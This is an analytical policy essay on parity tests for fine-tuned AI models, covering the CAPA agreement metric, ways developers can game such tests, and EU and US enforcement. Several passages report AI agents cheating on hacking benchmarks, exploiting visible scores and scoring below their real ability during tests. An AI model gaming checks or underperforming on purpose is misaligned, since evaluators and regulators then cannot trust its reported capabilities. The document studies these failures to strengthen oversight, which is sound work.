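Behaviour checks require someone to decide which behaviours matter. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss an alternative that looks for any change in a model's answers, question by question. It uses Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025).

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show. If *c*_obs is the observed agreement and *c*_exp is the agreement expected by chance,

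CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means that they agree perfectly.

A simple version of CAPA counts only the option each model chooses. In this example, the base and derived models each get 60 of 100 four-option questions right, and they choose the same option on 88. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right on 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%. When both are wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time, which adds 5.3 percentage points of agreement. The expected agreement is therefore 41.3%, and CAPA is (0.88 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413), or about 0.80.

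The next table compares that derived model with two others that also changed 12 of the base model's answers.

| Derived model | Score | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 12 wrong answers | 72 | 88% | 46.9% | 0.77 |
| Corrects 6 and loses 6 | 60 | 88% | 41.3% | 0.80 |
| Loses 12 right answers | 48 | 88% | 35.7% | 0.81 |

CAPA detects a change in the middle row that the score doesn't show. It also detects when a model replaces one wrong answer with another. But it barely distinguishes a model that improved by 12 points from one that declined by 12, so it can't replace a capability test. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a model might answer every easy question as before and improve greatly at the next level of difficulty. Its answers would then have changed little even though its capability had risen a lot.

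The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. This uses more information, but it makes a fixed cut-off hard to set. Imagine a model that gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of the other three on every question. If testers compare it with itself, the observed agreement is

0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52.

The observed and expected agreement are both 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52, so CAPA is 0. A regulator with a cut-off of 0.8 would class the model as different from itself. Testers would first have to measure the base model's CAPA with itself, then judge the derived model by how far its CAPA with the base falls below that value.

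CAPA would almost certainly miss the difference between model D and its base, which is in how D responds to harmful requests in ordinary conversation. CAPA works on multiple-choice questions, and D answers those much as its base does. Goel and colleagues suggest a version for questions without answer options, but according to Pacchiardi and colleagues nobody tested it, and it looks for exact matches, which are rare in free conversation.

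Goel and colleagues also found a problem for parity tests that use AI judges. When they asked nine models to mark other models' answers, the judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A model distilled from the judge, or from a model closely related to it, might therefore get a higher mark than it deserves. Testers should use a judge from an unrelated model family or, better still, questions with answers that a program can check.

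### The verdict on model D

A direct comparison of responses to harmful requests would catch model D. Let *h*ᵣ be the reference model's rate of harmful responses and *h*ₘ the derived model's. A safety test could require both

*h*ₘ ≤ *h*ᵣ + *δ* and *h*ₘ ≤ *t*,

where *δ* is a small margin and *t* is a fixed limit. If the base model complies with 3% of harmful requests and D with 95%, even 50 requests would settle the matter. Small accidental losses need far more, for the same reasons as small gains in capability.

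The next step depends on how people will access the model. If D runs only on a company's servers, the company can add filters around it and test the whole system. The company should not offer D to the public without such protections.

If D's weights will be public, D needs a full assessment unless the base model's assessors found the risk acceptable even without refusals. Those assessors should also have considered how many people would use a version like D. Thousands of such versions are already online, so the developer of a popular open-weight model should expect somebody to publish one. If the assessors took this into account, a second full assessment would add little, though a platform could still reasonably refuse to host D.

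## How each test can be gamed

A developer that runs a parity test on its own model can influence the verdict without falsifying any scores. The verdict depends on the gap between the derived model's score and the reference model's, so the developer benefits if the first is low or the second is high, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard developers benefit from high scores. With a compute proxy, the developer benefits from using less computation, or at least from reporting less.

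Developers also want customers to see high scores, which provides some protection because a regulator can compare the scores in a parity test with those in the launch announcement and ask about any difference. This works only for benchmarks that appear in both, and most companies don't advertise their models' scores on questions about pathogens.

### Openings in each test

| Opening | Strict test | Aggregate test | Category test | Compute proxy |
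|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an awkward benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding benchmarks that will not change | No | Yes | No | No |
| Choosing a flattering reference model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the base's compute |
| Testing the two models with unequal effort | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Picking among several runs or versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Offsetting a gain with losses | No | Yes | Only if it averages within a domain | No |
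| Staying just below a compute limit | No | No | No | Yes |

Choosing the benchmarks is probably the most powerful of these methods. Of the six benchmarks, model B, the cyber specialist, outscores the base model only on the cyber exercises. If its developer leaves them out, B passes a strict test even with no margin.

Such an obvious omission would attract questions, but a developer could also include a benchmark on which scores have little room to rise. According to Vals AI's archived results page *GPQA Diamond*, the best models scored about 95% on that set of science questions in September 2026. If the reference model scores 95%, a derived model can score at most 5 points higher, however much more capable it is.

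The EU Code also appears to let a company choose a different reference model for each risk. It could compare its model with a strong biology model for biological weapons and a strong hacking model for cyberattacks, even if neither reference combines the two skills. If an assessor has found a strong model's risks acceptable, a weaker model should be acceptable too, so choosing a strong reference isn't necessarily gaming. The choice is more suspicious when nobody has assessed the reference, which the Code allows for models that were on the market before the Code came out.

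If a test averages scores across benchmarks, losses elsewhere can hide a gain in hacking, as they do for model B. Those losses may matter little to the developer if its customers only want a hacking tool. The developer can also dilute a gain by adding benchmarks on which the model's score doesn't change. Adding six of those to the original six would cut the maths tutor's average gain from 2 points to 1.

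A company near the EU's compute limit can choose favorable estimates, since the European Commission allows an error of 30% in each. The company can also start from a base model that took more compute to train, which raises the limit. If the regulator looks at each modification separately, several companies could modify a model in turn, each using less than a third of the original compute. Few companies would need these methods, because fine-tuning can produce large gains with far less compute than the limit.

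### Documented cases of benchmark gaming

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions privately in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

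To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The difference is well within the error of the scores, but a company that published only the better result would still gain four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

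Companies that test more versions also collect more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the published Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks.

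In several cases from 2026, agents got credit for tasks they had not really done. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited every attempt. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Strict instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. This matters for category tests because they rely on this kind of benchmark.

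The benchmarks are often easy to exploit. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated auditor that found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. The paper also cites the model IQuest-Coder-V1, which copied about a quarter of its correct answers on a software benchmark where its claimed score was 81.4%.

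Public benchmarks can also leak into training data without anyone intending to cheat. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. Such flaws are especially harmful in a parity test because they can hide a real capability gain.

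### What carries over to parity tests

Most of these cases involved inflated scores. Picking among runs, versions, benchmarks and set-ups works just as well for lowering them. Training on the test questions would backfire, because a derived model that has memorised the answers will score higher and is more likely to fail.

Suppose a derived model has an unacceptable gain, and a well-designed test would pass it only 5% of the time. If its developer can repeat the test 20 times and report one result, the chance of getting at least one pass is

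1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The developer could also report the reference model's best run and the derived model's worst. For coding agents, whose scores vary a lot from run to run, this could hide a gain of several points.

Unequal effort can hide much more. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions, changed GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a more extreme case caused by an honest mistake. Its model, Soofi S, first scored 9.8 on a maths benchmark with settings that cut off its longer answers, then 79.4 after the developers corrected the settings.

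The Soofi S team then retested every model with the corrected settings. A less scrupulous developer could correct them only for the reference model, and outsiders might never find out. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that companies often publish coding scores with very little information about the tools, prompts and sampling used. Samwald and colleagues require enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower a model's scores, but a developer has more reason to look for such bugs in the reference model than in the derived one.

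Inflated scores can also help a derived model pass if they belong to the reference. If both models have memorised a share *c* of a benchmark's answers, a real gain of *g* on the remaining questions raises the overall score by only

(1 − *c*) × *g*.

With 40% of the answers memorised, B's 12-point gain would look like 7.2 points.

Cheating by the reference model could completely hide a derived model's gain. Suppose the reference passes 41.5% of hacking tasks but solves only 26.1% legitimately, like the average model in Kouremetis's study. A derived model that never cheats and solves 38% would seem 3.5 points weaker, although it is about 12 points better. This could easily happen by accident. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, comparing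 them with an older model that cheats more would understate their improvement.

Models can also score below their real ability during a test, and the EU Code requires testers to minimise this risk.

### Fixing the list in advance

Fixing the benchmark list before testing starts prevents a developer from dropping a benchmark after seeing the result, but companies are unlikely to agree on a list by themselves. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. When lists differ this much, one chosen to favor the developer's model doesn't stand out. These were marketing choices, though, and companies might choose differently for a regulator.

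A fixed list also goes out of date. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) adds that more capable agents may find shortcuts that were harmless when designers built the benchmark. But Wang and colleagues used repairs to reduce the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws.

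The list therefore needs regular revision, preferably by someone other than the developers, and testers should rerun both models whenever the list changes. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of questions. A parity test could reasonably require the same.

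### Hiding the questions

Hidden or rotating questions make it harder to train on the answers. They also show whether an improvement is real. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) used private test sets to check whether coding agents exploited a publicly visible score, and 12 of 13 did so on at least one of 34 tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, also limited how often agents could submit answers and how much feedback they received, and it cut off internet access for some tasks.

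Hiding the test questions doesn't prevent all gaming. *Bad Genius* (2026) examines agents with scaffolds that another AI has tuned to raise a benchmark score. Some of the tricks this produces work across the whole benchmark, so they also work on hidden questions of the same kind. A developer can also give the derived model worse tools than the reference model without seeing the questions.

It is also hard to keep test questions secret when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there. The Code forbids companies from storing or analysing the inputs from outside evaluators' tests without permission, which should help if companies obey it.

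### Giving both models to one evaluator

An independent evaluator can prevent unequal effort and selective reporting if it publishes every run. Singh and colleagues want similar rules for Chatbot Arena, which would ban withdrawing scores and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Epoch AI thinks a standard scaffold is usually good enough for comparing models, though it may not show what the best models can do. An evaluator should therefore look for the best set-up for each model.

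Under the EU Code, a company that passes the parity test need not hire an outside evaluator. This leaves a gap, because the company can run the test itself. It would be better for an outsider to run the light-weight benchmarks on both models, which should be fairly cheap, and for a pass to exempt the company only from a longer outside evaluation.

### Reviewing the training data

A review of the training data can find leaked test questions that scores don't reveal. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* discloses that the Soofi S training data contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, the collection that includes GPQA Diamond. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during the later part of training. The rise was gradual and no larger than the gains on some other benchmarks, so the developers didn't notice the leak. Outsiders found the questions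 because the data were public.

Reviewers can't always clearly distinguish leaked questions from legitimate practice. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that Olmo 3's open training data includes items that work much like test questions. Most developers keep their original training data secret, so someone modifying a model may have no way to check the base model for leaked questions.

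The modifier's own data is usually much easier to review because there is far less of it, and it shows what the modifier was trying to improve. If the data consists mainly of hacking exercises but the cyber score hasn't changed, an evaluator should find out why. The explanation may be innocent, because such training sometimes fails, as it did with gpt-oss. The Code already requires companies to give evaluation teams relevant training data where appropriate.

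### Are strict tests harder to game?

Strict tests count every score, which rules out offsetting and dilution and makes repeating the test less useful. Suppose a model has unacceptable gains on two benchmarks, and on each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing each one. In 20 attempts, it has about a 5% chance of passing both in the same attempt. If the developer can choose a different attempt for each benchmark, the chance rises to 41%, so the rules should require all scores to come from the same attempt.

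But these protections apply only to benchmarks on the list. The Code lets the company choose that list, and a short one that omits hacking would let B through. Campos argues that the Code is hard to game because each specific measure serves a general duty to keep risk acceptable. This is partly right, since B would still fail the condition on known differences if its developer admitted having trained it to hack. But Campos also expected Meta, which had not signed the Code, to look for easy interpretations of the legal text, and signatories have some of the same incentives.

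A category test with benchmarks that a regulator chooses is therefore probably harder to game than a strict test with benchmarks that the developer chooses. A strict test on a broad list of benchmarks from the regulator would be even harder to game, but the maths tutor would fail it.

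## Who can enforce a parity rule

Letting a regulator choose the benchmarks makes a parity test harder to game, but someone still has to run the test and act when a model fails. The developer knows most about the model, but it also has the least reason to stop the release. Outside evaluators, regulators, hosting platforms and the base model's licensor have less to gain from a pass, but each lacks either information or the power to act.

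### The developer and its evaluators

A developer has the derived model's weights and training data and knows what it was trying to achieve. It can withhold the model at no legal cost, and the test adds little to the evaluations it would run anyway. A small modifier may know much less about the base model, and Williams and colleagues point out that it may therefore be unable to identify the risks of its own changes.

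An outside evaluator sees only what its contract allows. It can publish a warning, but it can't stop a release unless a regulator or the developer has agreed to wait for its verdict. The developer pays for the evaluation, which can delay the release by up to a month or so.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators appointed by the European Commission can get the same access as the company's own employees, including to the weights and source code. The Commission must consider any contracts between the evaluator and the company over at least the previous 12 months. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record the evaluation, which helps keep test questions secret.

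### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can start by asking for information. Mätzler reports that the Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information" and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions. If the information isn't enough, the Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what it can then request from a provider:

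- steps to comply with the provider's duties
- measures to reduce a risk, if the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

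Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for intentional or negligent violations, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, so misusing its parity test is not automatically an offence, but a company that skipped work because of a bad comparison may have failed in its duties under the Act.

The Commission has begun to mention the harshest of these powers in public. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

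The EU AI Office is shorter of staff than of legal powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also helps the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

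The office will therefore depend on tips. It has opened a secure tool for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build AI systems on a model complain about the model's provider. Whistleblowers are probably the most likely to expose a rigged parity test, since the evidence (discarded runs, worse tools for the derived model) stays inside the company.

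Someone who modifies an older base model may also lack the documentation they need for a good comparison. According to the European Commission, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Modifiers too small to count

These powers apply to providers, and a modifier who stays below the one-third compute limit normally doesn't count as a provider. Suppose a two-person company made model B, the cyber specialist, with a few hours of fine-tuning. The Commission could not normally fine the company or request a recall of B under these provisions. It could ask the provider of the base model to act, but if the base model has open weights, B would remain available even after the provider withdrew the base model.

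Liability law still applies. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that anyone who customises a model must take reasonable care to prevent harm, and that anyone who substantially modifies one becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Liability gives careless companies a reason to test, but it protects poorly against the worst risks because it applies only after harm has occurred, and a two-person company could never pay for the damage from a large cyberattack.

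Hacker and Holweg would close much of the gap by combining the compute limit with "consequence scanning", a structured look at whom a change could harm and how. Fine-tuning on risky data or changing the weights to disable safeguards would then count as substantial, however little compute it took. The makers of B and D would both have duties, but lighter ones than a full provider's, mainly a proportionate risk evaluation before release. Minor changes would need only an internal analysis and documentation.

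This is a better legal criterion than compute alone. It would also cover thousands of people, many of them hobbyists, who have already published models like D, and the AI Office would have to find them before it could enforce the rule.

### Government access in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

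The US government has already intervened forcefully in model releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July the government cleared a broad launch. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this de facto licensing, and the effect on the companies involved seems much the same as that of formal licensing.

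No public document specifies whether the arrangement applies to modified versions. The order refers to "model(s) under development" and to "new AI models" but does not define "new" or mention fine-tuning or derivatives. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists its coverage among the matters still unclear.

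Under the order's wording, a derived model could be covered if its cyber abilities were above the threshold. That would be a fixed ceiling, not a parity test. Model B's 12-point gain would matter only if it put B above the threshold, and a derived model no better than a covered base could still be covered. A small modifier can't check this alone because the test is classified, but the order envisages developers asking the government for a determination.

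### Hosted models, open weights and platforms

The American episode also shows that decisions about hosted models are much easier to enforce. Anthropic's models became unavailable to the public within days of the order and came back on 1 July. A developer can similarly withdraw a hosted derived model that fails a late test.

Testing a model after its weights have been published changes little. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Casper and colleagues count three million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b. At that rate, a model would be downloaded about 2.8 million times during the 20 business days that the EU Code treats as enough for most evaluations. Many of those downloads would be repeats by the same users or by automated systems, but a single copy is enough for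 someone to make and share more. A failed test could still be used to stop new downloads, warn users and inform the next release.

For open weights, the platform that hosts the files is the last party that can do much to enforce a parity rule. It can inspect the weights before anyone else downloads them, and it can refuse or remove them without proving that anyone broke the law. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, an open language model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive message board, but people who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

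A platform knows much less about how a model was made. It normally has the weights and the uploader's description, but not the training data. A strict platform may also lose uploads to a lax one. Hacker and Holweg want hosting services to have legal duties similar to those of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, such as providing ways to report and remove harmful models. If the same duties applied to every large host, uploaders would gain less by moving.

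### The base model's licence

The company that released the base model can attach conditions to its use. In principle, its licence could require anyone who modifies the model to run a parity test before publishing their version. This condition would take almost no effort to write, and it would apply even to modifiers whose compute use is far below any compute limit.

Existing licences show which conditions companies think are worth imposing. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires distributors of derived models to begin the models' names with "Llama 3", and it forbids certain uses. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Many other open-weight models use the MIT or Apache licences, which allow almost any modification, so a parity clause would be a big change.

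To enforce a licence, the company that issued it has to discover the breach itself, identify the modifier and persuade a platform or a court to act, possibly in another country. It might do this to a commercial rival, but it is much less likely to sue an anonymous hobbyist who has removed a model's refusals. An attacker who plans to commit a serious crime won't worry about breach of contract. Licence conditions are mostly useful because they give platforms a clear reason to remove a model.

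### Proving which base a model came from

To enforce its licence, an owner has to know that a model was derived from its own model. A regulator applying the one-third rule also has to know which model was the base, because the limit depends on the base model's compute, and so does anyone who wants to reuse the base model's assessment. A score comparison alone requires less information. The EU Code, for example, accepts a reference model other than the base, so a company could pass without publicly identifying the base.

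In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming its base model. A user traced it to Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 through a leaked identifier rather than a test, and Cursor then confirmed it. Moonshot said the use was authorised. A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, which means Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the EU's limit.

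In another case, which remains disputed, an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported in July 2025 a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that it had built its model by further training someone else's. A high correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models correlate as strongly.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether one model was derived from another that needs only the models' outputs. The test gives both models the same prompts, counts how often their next words match, and checks whether they match significantly more often than those of unrelated models. On over 600 models, 90–95% of those the test flagged were derived, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. The largest model tested had only 4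 billion parameters.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares models' weights to tell whether they are related. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every related pair, even when one model had been heavily fine-tuned. These tests can fail if someone deliberately disguises the weights, so the researchers designed another that matches the models' internal activity. It could trace parts of Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, the larger model that Meta had pruned to make it.

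Weight comparisons are good evidence when both sets of weights are available. If the derived model is hosted, the tester has only its outputs, and could miss 10–20% of derived models. Both methods can show that two models are related, but not always which came first or whether both came from a third.

Comparing weights won't reveal distillation, in which a company trains its own small model on a stronger model's answers. The comparison will correctly show that the two models are unrelated, even though the small model's new abilities came from the stronger one. A regulator would need the training records to establish where those abilities came from.

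### What it would cost to test every derived model

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, about twice the figure Williams and colleagues gave earlier that year. The total is almost certainly higher now. Nobody knows exactly how many of these models are derived from others, because uploaders don't have to name the base model. One million is a convenient round estimate, and readers can scale the results to a different number.

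The estimate uses the demanding statistical rule described earlier, under which testers must rule out a 2-point gain with 95% confidence. It also assumes that

- 10% of answers flip between the base and the derived model, and testers already have the base model's answers
- an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing the whole test
- the strict test has ten benchmarks, the aggregate test averages the same ten, and the category test has two
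- computation costs $1 per million tokens, an ordinary question takes 2,000 tokens, and a hacking exercise takes a million.

The strict test then needs about 3,350 questions per benchmark and the category test about 2,100. The aggregate test needs only 1,550 in all, because it establishes just one number. The table shows the cost of each test when every benchmark consists of ordinary questions and when one benchmark consists of hacking exercises.

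| Test | Questions per model | Ordinary questions only: per model | Per million models | With one hacking benchmark: per model | Per million models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 33,500 | $67 | $67 million | $3,410 | $3.4 billion |
| Aggregate | 1,550 | $3 | $3 million | $158 | $158 million |
| Category | 4,200 | $8 | $8 million | $2,104 | $2.1 billion |

The prices are invented, and a large model could cost ten times as much to run, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A big platform could afford to put ordinary questions to every model it hosts, but the cheapest test is the one that passes model B. Nearly all the cost of a useful category test comes from the hacking exercises, and nobody has 2,100 good ones. The figures also leave out worst-case fine-tuning, which is needed for open weights and could cost more than the tests.

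False alarms would be a bigger problem than the computing bill. If each harmless model has a 20% chance of failing the test, up to 200,000 in a million would need a fuller assessment. The AI Office's 36 evaluators, each working 1,600 hours a year, would need about 17 years to spend even one hour on each of the million models.

Testing every model is therefore a bad plan. It is also unnecessary, because most derived models come from bases too weak to worry about or involve changes with no obvious link to a dangerous domain. If a quick check of the base, training data and safeguards ruled out 99% of the million models, running the category test on the rest would cost about $21 million, which a large company or a government could afford. About 2,000 harmless models would still fail and need a second look. That would be a lot of work for 36 people, but not an unreasonable amount for a platform,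 a regulator and the original developers together.

### Joint testing and a shared repository

Hacker and Holweg propose a way to share the work. Testers run a set of tests on the original model, repeat them on the modified model, and examine the differences. The original developer cooperates or at least provides access to the unmodified version. The same tests work no matter how many companies modify the model.

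Their main purpose is to establish who is responsible for a fault. In one example, a company adapts a model to judge who can get car insurance, and the adapted model discriminates. The original model's provider is ultimately responsible if the original discriminates in the same way, and the modifier is responsible if only the adapted version does. The same results could serve a parity test. If B solves far more of the cyber exercises than its base, the comparison shows both that B needs an assessment and who should do it.

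To make such comparisons possible, Hacker and Holweg want a voluntary repository where providers deposit unmodified reference versions of their models. They consider this technically feasible because the files range from gigabytes to terabytes, but they accept that uploading the training data would be impractical. A second voluntary registry would record the main features of modified models.

New legislation could give providers a reason to take part. If a provider had not deposited a reference version, courts could presume that its base model was at fault until the provider showed otherwise. The provider could do this without handing over its weights, either through documentation or by giving evidence confidentially to a neutral third party.

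The repository would help most with hosted models, because their developers may retire them while derived versions are still in use. It would help less with open-weight models, since anyone can already keep a copy. The modifiers' registry looks weaker. Careful companies would sign up, but people who strip out safeguards have no reason to, and the proposed presumption would put pressure on original providers rather than on these modifiers.

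An obvious objection is that joint testing burdens small developers, and Hacker and Holweg concede that their full approach could be prohibitive for them. They would let small firms that mainly customise existing models use a lighter approach, consisting of consequence scanning, codes of conduct and template documents, without changing the firms' liability for harm. The lighter approach is reasonable for the customer-service version and the maths tutor. For the cyber specialist, it would remove the test where it is needed, because a firm's size doesn't indicate how dangerous its model is.

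A better concession would be to make the test less expensive but keep it compulsory for worrying models. If the repository stored the base model's answer to every question, a small developer could use a paired comparison, which needs about a quarter as many questions as an unpaired one, without running the base model. The repository's staff would have to do the marking, since publishing the questions and answers would make the test easy to game and could spread dangerous information. CERRE points out that under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, how broadly a provider defines its first assessment determines how much reassessment others must do later. The same applies here. The original developer usually has more money and staff, so it is in the best position to do the extra work once for everyone.
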